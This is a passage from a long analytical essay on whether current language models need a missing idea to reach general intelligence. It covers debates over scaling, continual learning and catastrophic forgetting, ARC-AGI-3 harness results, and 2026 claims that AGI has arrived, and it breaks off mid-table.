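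Some of LeCun's earlier arguments have held up poorly. In 2022 he said that no LLM would ever learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. A year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions. He also argued that errors must accumulate in long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which is about 1 in 23,000 for a 1% error rate and 1,000 tokens. The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, but models that reason at length often notice and correct their errors, and they now produce correct proofs and programs far longer than 1,000 tokens. LeCun has narrowed his claim accordingly. He told his Seoul audience that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that the difficulty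 lies in the much less predictable world outside them.

### A learning algorithm in the human cortex

Byrnes, whose low estimate of the brain's computing needs came up earlier, makes the boldest version of the argument. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, that LLMs do not have it, and that the human cortex proves it exists:

1. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of cells. Byrnes believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm and start with random connections.
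2. The design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and it changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.
3. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, for which evolution could not have prepared them.
4. A compact algorithm for general learning therefore exists, and nobody has worked out what it is. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex, but none of them has led to a program with comparable abilities.

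Byrnes expects an AI built on this algorithm to need about a thousandth of the training compute that LLMs used in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single RTX 4090 gaming card could perform in about a year at peak speed.

The cortex proves that a physical system can learn in this way, but the method may not be simple, since the brain is extremely complicated. Critics also suggest that the cortex, like an LLM, may mainly build a large predictive model, and that the important differences lie in older parts of the brain that supply motives and rewards. In that case, developers could reach AGI by adding parts to an LLM. Even if Byrnes is right about the cortex, LLMs may reach AGI by a different method, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

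His favourite test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. No AI has done this, but very few people could either. Most employees depend on a manager to set their tasks and keep the project on course. The test is fair for human civilisation as a whole, but too hard for a first prototype.

Byrnes has also adjusted his position. He used to predict that LLMs would plateau, but said in early 2026 that "plateau" was the wrong word. He expects LLMs to keep improving in some directions but stay below people in others, just as chess programs keep improving at chess without becoming generally intelligent. He conceded that LLMs are more powerful than he would have predicted if he had been forced to guess. He still claims that they do worse the further a task is from anything in their training data.

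The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis counts against that claim. Byrnes had cited the problem and its $1 million prize to show that a very valuable idea can stay undiscovered despite strong incentives. The proof took 167 years to find, which still supports his point, but an LLM helped find it, and the solution was in no training set.

### One missing idea, many, or none

Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, rejects the search for a single missing ingredient. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one does not bring progress on the others. One of them is grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. Anthropologists study grounding in how people acquire concepts through their bodies, and courts rely on it when they need a witness's words to refer to real events.

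One good learning method could satisfy several constraints, even if they belong to different academic subjects, so builders may not need 23 separate inventions. A newborn knows nothing about contracts or courts, but later learns about both with the same brain it uses to learn to walk.

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, goes further and claims that neural networks cannot produce AGI at any scale because they are static functions without the structure that intelligence requires. Unless he can say which structure is missing, his argument would also rule out intelligence in the brain, which is itself a network of neurons. His strongest point is that a finished network cannot reorganise itself, but engineers may be able to change that.

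People who expect scaling to be enough reply that critics have announced many limits that models later passed. In 2012 Hector Levesque proposed a test built from sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", in which a reader needs common sense to tell what "it" refers to. By 2019 a language model could answer 90% of such questions. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, the psychologist Gary Marcus declared that deep learning was hitting a wall. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* gives one reason such claims so often fail: "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model that fails a question may succeed if someone rewords it or gives the model more time to work through it.

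This record should make readers doubt any claim that LLMs will never do a particular task. It is weaker evidence that scaling alone is enough, because developers also added human feedback, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, long reasoning and tools. If every successful addition counts as part of the current approach, no result could show that the approach needed a new idea. Critics also make their position impossible to refute when they replace each test that LLMs pass with a harder one. Their more modest claim that LLMs use far more examples than people do still stands, and high scores on a fixed test cannot refute it.

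Better evidence on scaling may come from the laboratories. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A steady fall in perplexity would show that pre-training is still improving, but not that the models generalise better.

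### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

The most widely cited evidence that experts support the missing-idea view is a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, for a report published in March 2025. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About two thirds of respondents worked in universities and a fifth in companies.

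AAAI's respondents were volunteers, and researchers with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. If AAAI had chosen them at random from all AI researchers, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. University researchers have less money at stake in scaling than staff at large laboratories do, and less experience with the newest unreleased models.

The survey question's wording matters more than the sample. A respondent who thought LLMs needed one small addition would give the same answer as someone who thought the whole field was pursuing the wrong approach. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing at the time, because models trained to reason at length had been on the market for only a few months. The survey therefore shows that most respondents did not expect scale alone to be enough, but not that they agreed on a missing idea or would answer the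 same way after the results of 2026.

Expert opinion on AGI can change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that LLMs drafted and human researchers checked, describes two large surveys held a year apart. In the second, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the first. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

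### How long a new idea would take

Many people who think an idea is missing conclude that AGI is far away. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this does not follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In its usual mathematical form, the probability that the wait exceeds another *t* years is:

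*T* / (*T* + *t*)

LLMs and the transformer date from 2017, so *T* is 9 years for an advance of that size. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes *T* 16 years for a larger advance. He gives the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance, and the last column comes from the same formula.

| Size of the next advance | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the LLM | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
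| As large as deep learning | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter, because far more people now work on AI. Money is also going into the search. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion in two years, although not all of them are looking for a replacement for LLMs. Experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have also become affordable. One 2025 estimate put the cost of a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000, falling to about $30,000 five years later.

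ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to building up computing power, which the laboratories now have. He thinks they will not risk a new paradigm while scaling the old one still produces results. If progress stopped, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had before making progress again.

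The argument's weak point is its assumption that one of those proposals would work. Lindy's law estimates when some advance as large as the LLM will come, but that advance might not be the one AGI needs. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without finding Byrnes's algorithm. The rule also leaves a one in four chance that even the smaller advance comes after 2053, as the last column of the table shows. Alexander is right that a missing idea doesn't guarantee a long delay, but his calculation doesn't rule one out.

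### Whether AI systems could find the idea

The wait could be much shorter if AI systems did the research. OpenAI and Anthropic say this has begun. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Anthropic said that month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

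Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The two companies also have a financial interest in the answer. In the week Anthropic first offered its shares to the public, Zvi discussed OpenAI's graphs of research acceleration in *AI #195*. He thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that they might not.

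Even an accurate figure would mostly describe work within the present paradigm. A laboratory could hand over 90% of its programming and experiments to AI and still be pursuing the wrong approach. Speeding up researchers' work also helps less when computing time limits progress. If half of a project's time goes to researchers' work and half to waiting for training runs, an AI that did all of the researchers' work instantly would only double the project's speed.

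Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search as earlier software tools did, but not to find the answer themselves. He doubts that successive models can build up knowledge as generations of scientists do. A network that trains on its own unfiltered output learns nothing new, because its probabilities already match that output. If it trains on its own conclusions instead, he fears it will learn its mistakes too and reason from them later. Experiments and formal proofs can remove many of those mistakes, which helps to explain why progress in mathematics has been so fast.

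An AI could search for some of the proposed missing ideas more easily than others. Learning efficiency is easy to measure, for example by the prediction error a learner reaches after reading a fixed amount of text, so an AI could test thousands of candidate algorithms on small networks. This approach would suit the gaps that Chollet and Sutskever describe, although it would miss an algorithm that works well only at large scale. Nobody has an equally quick test for whether a system can run a company for ten years.

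For AI research to keep speeding up without further help, each improvement in AI would have to make the next one at least as easy to reach. Suppose better models raise a laboratory's output by 20%, the extra output leads to models that add 10%, and those lead to models that add 5%. If each gain continues to be half the previous one, the total increase levels off at about 40% unless the laboratory adds people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues studied this feedback and found that it is not yet self-sustaining.

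## Software for memory and learning after training

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects large neural networks to be a key part of any AGI, and he is also open about what they lack. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him as saying that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, reports a similar list from a summit in Delhi a month later. Three abilities recur in these interviews:

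- Continual learning is lasting learning from new experience after training has ended.
- Memory, as Hassabis describes it, should keep what is important and drop the rest, as the brain does.
- Consistent reasoning means that a system does not fail at easy versions of problems it can solve. A current model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then make an elementary mistake when someone words a question in a certain way.

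Hassabis now expects these gaps to close soon. The December and October estimates below come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and the June estimate comes from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

| When Hassabis spoke | His estimate of the time until AGI |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years |
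| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years |

The middle of his range moved from about 2033 to 2029 in ten months. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. It also reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. None of this measures continual learning or memory, so the estimate is an informed opinion from someone who also sells AI.

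### The context window

When the office from the earlier example explains its unusual filing rules to an AI model, the model can keep them in its context window, in notes outside the model, or in its weights (also called parameters).

When a transformer computes the next token, it compares its current position with every earlier token in its context window, including any documents and its own intermediate steps, and draws on the relevant ones. This lets a model quickly learn and apply a filing rule that appears only once in the context, without any change to its weights.

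Supplying information in a model's input text stops working when the text gets too long. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Models also use long texts less reliably than short ones. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a single fact in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the text might say that a character lives beside a particular opera house, and the question might ask which character has been to the city where the opera house is. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. Models have improved since, but not steadily. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found long-context reasoning to be worse in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September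 2026, than in the model it replaced.

When the window is full, the harness has to remove something. It can cut off the oldest text (truncation) or replace it with a summary (compaction). A summary saves space but may leave out a detail that matters later. If a colleague mentions on Monday that one client has two accounts, Tuesday's summary might omit the remark, and on Friday the model would file an invoice under the wrong account.

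### Notes outside the model

A model or its harness can save notes to a file or database. In a later conversation, the harness searches this store and copies the passages it finds into the context window. The store can be almost any size, people can read and correct it, and a new model can use an older model's notes.

Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, reports an example of such a handover. Google's small model Gemini Flash scored 37.33 on a set of public puzzle games. With notes written by GPT-5.6, a larger OpenAI model, it scored 96.42 and used a third as many output tokens. These figures are Agno's own. If the notes described the same games that Gemini Flash then played, they worked like a walkthrough, and the result is evidence of good storage rather than better learning.

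Notes can fail at three points. The model may not write down something that turns out to matter. The search may miss a relevant note, for instance when the user asks where an invoice from a roofing company goes and the note refers to "construction clients". And the note may reach the context window but not be enough for the task, because many skills are hard to put into words. For example, a beginner given a thousand pages of chess advice by a grandmaster would still lose to an average club player for a long time.

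### Why new training erases old skills

A model's weights can hold skills that nobody knows how to write down, and what training stores there affects later answers without a retrieval step that could fail. Continuing to train a model on each day's work is the obvious way to give it lasting skills, but this tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, when they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network lost the first set of sums while learning the second.

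A network with only two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it computes

output = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

and both weights are 1. It has learned one task, which is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. The new task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, changing *w*₂ would not affect the answer, so training leaves it alone and raises *w*₁ from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has become 3 + 1 = 4.

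The network could have solved both tasks with weights of 3 and −1. Training did not find those weights because it measured only the error on the new task. An LLM has billions of weights, but many of them contribute to many skills, so training on a new task alone causes the same forgetting on a larger scale.

### Remedies for forgetting

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training. In the network above, replay would lead to the weights 3 and −1. Laboratories can use replay when they update a model every few months, but it takes too much computation to repeat each time a colleague explains a rule, because the model has to train again on a sample of everything it should retain.

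Another approach limits which weights may change. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, of which it uses only a few for any one token. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used heavily and that ordinary text used little. They then measured how far its score fell on a separate set of general-knowledge questions:

| Method of teaching new facts | Fall in the score on older knowledge |
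|---|---|
| Updating all weights | 89% |
| Training a small add-on to the network (LoRA) | 71% |
| Updating selected memory slots | 11% |

The model learned roughly as many new facts with the last method as with the other two. The 11% loss is a large improvement, but it would be serious if it recurred with every update. Isolated facts are also easier to confine to a few slots than a skill such as negotiation, which draws on much of what a person knows.

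The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a model the same new task. One trained it to imitate supplied answers, and the other used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Both led to similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills. They argue that a model practising on its own answers finds a solution close to its existing behaviour, while supplied answers can move it far from that behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the answers, which an office job does not always provide.

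Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study material. The model read a passage, rewrote it as a list of implications and trained on that list. The team used reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of list that worked best. When asked about the passage without seeing it again, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage itself and 47.0% after training on its own material. But the method did not solve forgetting, and the model's scores on earlier passages declined as it trained on new ones.

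Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding the changes after each task. In test-time training, a program trains a copy of the model on the few examples that come with a puzzle, often with rotated or recoloured versions added, and the copy then answers that puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits this technique with a score of 53.5% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the foundation's 2024 competition. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training and artificial training puzzles with a model of only 4 billion parameters. These results show that changing the weights can help a model with an unfamiliar task, but nothing the system learns from one puzzle carries over to the next.

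None of these experiments comes close to matching a clerk, who learns new rules and skills every day for years without losing the ability to do everything else. Companies also have practical reasons to keep weights frozen. If a model learned from every customer, its owner would have to store a separate version for each one or risk passing one customer's secrets to another. The owner would also have to keep repeating safety tests as the model changed.

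### How much experience a model needs

Forgetting would matter less if one or two examples were enough to change the weights in the right way. That would require high sample efficiency, and pre-training has very low sample efficiency. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organise a contest for training language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has met fewer than 100 million words. Alibaba reports that it trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times the upper limit for the child.

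The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3, which learned 119 languages and far more facts than any child. If each language had received an equal share of the text, the model would still have trained on about 2,300 times as many words per language as a child hears. The real ratio for English is higher because English received more than an equal share. The child also learns by seeing and touching things and by talking to people.

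Low sample efficiency makes forgetting worse. To make a model retain a single example, a training program has to take large steps or repeat the example many times, and both move the weights further from the values that older skills depend on. But the comparison with Qwen3 covers only learning that changes the weights. The same model can immediately apply a rule placed in its context window. The foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, was designed to measure how well a frozen model learns in this way.

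### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In each of ARC-AGI-3's small video games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one public game, the player has to discover that one shape is a character in a maze and that others are guards and patrols, then work out how to get past them. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones.

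The games wait for the player, so reaction speed does not matter, and thinking costs nothing in the score. Only actions count. If *h* is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed on a level and *a* is the number the AI needed, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing. Later levels also count more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A player who completes only the first three levels scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% if it matches the human baseline's efficiency, or 10% if it uses twice as many actions on each. An AI can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but its score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

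Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two completed every level. Its statement that people can solve all of the games therefore does not mean that most people can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. Official scores come from 55 harder games that developers cannot see.

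### One model with two harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, did badly on these games even though it had beaten the commercial game Pokémon FireRed. When OpenAI investigated, it found two problems in the foundation's harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and short notes, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also cut off the oldest text once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is about 42 frames if each of a frame's 4,096 cells takes one character.

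When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its official score suggests. But both settings are ordinary features of its service and aren't specific to ARC-AGI-3.

The foundation then tested Astra with both kinds of software. Its Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the hidden games for several settings of how long the model reasons:

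| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, score | Standard harness, cost | Provider Adapter, score | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

The widely reported comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used different harnesses. TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's best scores on the two harnesses are not directly comparable either, because those runs used different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Reasoning effort hardly affected the score with the adapter, but with the Standard harness Astra scored twice as high with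 no private reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize does not explain this. The reason may be that a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize still reports the Standard score because it thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. When OpenAI published its results for Sol, the foundation answered that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. A common setup is reasonable for ranking models, but the adapter score is more informative about whether the parts of a prototype exist, because a builder would use the best software available.

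Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's weights stayed frozen, so it did all of this learning in its context window. It kept compact notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game plus a bonus for each game they completed.

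### What better software can add to a model

Sol's and Astra's scores show that the harness and the model each make a large difference. Sol scored 38.3% with the better harness on the easier public games, while Astra scored 62.7% without it on the harder hidden games. Changing two settings would not have brought Sol to 99.9%, and a laboratory that tested Astra with a poor harness would have underestimated the model.

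Software that people write for particular games is weaker evidence, because part of the intelligence comes from the people who wrote it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness built around three of the public games. It raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on a further game. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from NVIDIA, compared with an official score of 30.2%, but the two results are hard to compare because NVIDIA's system played the public games. The foundation has released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

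A model can also fail because of how it receives the game. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested the same Google model on the first level of one game in four setups. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the level as a grid of numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when it received a picture. It needed 12 actions with a written description of the objects and 6 when it could write search programs, compared with about 10 for a person. Each setup had only one trial on one level, so the exact numbers mean little. The foundation disagrees that perception is the limit, since its testers found that models could play some games from the raw grid once they had the right strategy.

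Good software can also partly make up for small hardware. The foundation's yearly competition requires programs to run on one graphics card within nine hours, without an internet connection. Banwait's entry, which used a model that anyone can download, scored 16.53 on the hidden games, while the winner of an early round had scored 1.21. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the final winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56% by December. Its designers knew what kind of game to expect, so the score does not measure general intelligence. Still, it was higher than Astra's score with the Standard harness three months earlier, and the program used a tiny fraction of the hardware.

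### What the games leave out

The games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who sees a door open when a character steps on a switch can rely on that rule from then on, whereas an office worker who gets a quick answer to one email cannot conclude that the next will get one too. The games are also closed, meaning that each has a fixed goal and the screen shows when the player has finished a level. A manager who reorganises a department may wait two years to find out whether it was a good idea, and her colleagues may still disagree. ARC Prize itself points out both limits and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

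Most of the games take a person only a few minutes, and nothing learned in one has to be remembered for the next. A system can therefore get a perfect score without continual learning. It only has to remember what it has learned until the end of a game, which the adapter does well.

OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games, and *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence of similar training for the earlier tests. On one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. If Astra practised on similar games, its low action counts partly reflect experience that the human testers lacked.

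A model that scores highly on the games may still be inconsistent in ordinary work. Faisal reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter. Zvi, who uses such models daily, thought it was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

A harness can improve consistency by running the same question several times and taking the most common answer. If a model is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. But if an odd wording causes the model to answer wrongly in 80% of its attempts, the majority is right only 6% of the time. Voting reduces random mistakes but reinforces systematic ones, like those Hassabis describes. In arithmetic or code, a program can catch systematic mistakes by checking the answer. For questions of fact, the model needs to detect when it lacks the right answer.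 Artificial Analysis's knowledge test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. This hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, according to TNW.

### Engineering work or a missing principle

On one reading of this evidence, memory and learning are now engineering problems. Keeping Sol's reasoning and summarising old text instead of cutting it off raised its score, and neither change required a discovery. Developers also tend to build useful harness ideas into the models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into its reasoning model o1. Selective updates to memory slots could follow the same path. According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis said in October 2026 that he saw difficulties ahead but no insurmountable obstacle.

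The other reading is that these techniques work around an ability the models still lack. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that scale has added almost nothing to a system's ability to change its own structure. A large transformer remains a transformer, even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. This is too strong as a claim about complete systems, because a model with the right tools can write and run the decision tree. In one of ARC Prize's trials, Astra had access to a code sandbox and wrote separate programs for finding its way through a maze, fighting guards and predicting patrols. Kriuk is more convincing in arguing that people still do some of the adapting. When a model adapts through prompts, retrieval and harnesses, engineers have usually chosen what it stores and when it looks things up.

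Hassabis does not fully accept the engineering view. When Kantrowitz asked him in January, he said it was not yet clear whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, and that, if pushed, he would expect one or two big innovations to be needed as well.

The evidence favours the engineering view for tasks that last hours and depend on knowledge that fits into notes. For skills that take months to acquire and are hard to write down, the best results so far come from small experiments in which models still forget some of what they had learned. A prototype needs this kind of lasting learning to meet Voss's standard, but not to show broad competence.

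A long trial in a real job could show which of the two views is right. Suppose a firm gives the same unfamiliar work to an AI system and several new employees for six months. The system may write and search notes and update its own weights, but its engineers may not change it after the first day. Each week, the firm measures how well the system and the employees handle new cases, and retests the system on skills it had at the start. If the system keeps improving about as fast as the employees and loses none of its old skills, known parts are enough and the remaining work is engineering.

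If the system's progress levels off after a few weeks while the employees keep improving, the firm should check what was in the context window when the system made its mistakes. If the right notes were missing, better storage and search might fix the problem. But if the right notes were usually there and the system still worked like a beginner, more memory would not help, and the failure would be strong evidence of a missing principle. Laboratories would then need a way to turn experience into skill, probably by changing the model's weights quickly without damaging what it has already learned.

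## Whether the systems of 2026 are already a prototype

Two of the industry's best-known executives said in September 2026 that AGI was already here, without waiting for a trial of this kind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an account of the press briefing, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day name Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*.

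Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He added that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips and that 400,000 more would follow, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). NVIDIA had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. This was Huang's second such announcement of the year (TechSpot, 2026). He made the first on Lex Fridman's podcast, well before Astra came out (Tom's Guide, *'I think we've achieved AGI'*).

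Readers had little to judge these claims by except the commercial interest behind them, which does not make them false. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web says that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter. But the company made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

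The claims grew after Claude and Levent Alpöge published their proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence two days later, without naming a model. LeCun replied by repeating his point about self-driving cars. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, was more cautious. Inc. Russia reports that in late November he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he did not think it had already arrived.

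### The case that AGI came with the first chatbots

Some researchers date AGI several years earlier than Brockman and Huang do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued in a 2023 essay that the LLMs of that time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this reasoning treats generality and level of performance as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas accepts that an LLM trains on a single task, predicting the next word, but considers this task special because it demands knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Once a model has mastered language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

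In humans, language and reasoning are separable. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that LLMs do not separate language and reasoning so cleanly. His answer is reasonable, because a machine may reach general competence in a different way than people do.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, made a related case in *Nature* in February 2026. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that by reasonable standards it does. They pointed out that no person is good at everything or free of mistakes, so critics should not require a machine to be.

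Two veterans of the early AGI projects disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. He expects it to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. This may describe a mature AGI well, but it is too demanding for a first one, since a prototype can be wasteful and a human-level system need not learn better than a human.

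Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. That objection is odd, because a machine that can do whatever Goertzel can do in his work would be close to human level by definition. His complaint that the system lacks a creative spark is more serious, and the results of November bear on it. Besides the Riemann proof, Inc. Russia describes an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed with Astra, and a new mathematical description of particle physics that Nathaniel Craig proposed with the same model.

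Physicists are still debating both proposals. The proof is better established. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by November 27, and the proof passed all the main ones, although the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet officially recognised the problem as solved. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so not all the creativity came from the AI.

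### A score for general intelligence

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

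To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities. They chose ten, weighted each at 10%, and adapted human tests of them for AI models. A model that scores 100% in total counts as AGI.

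| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
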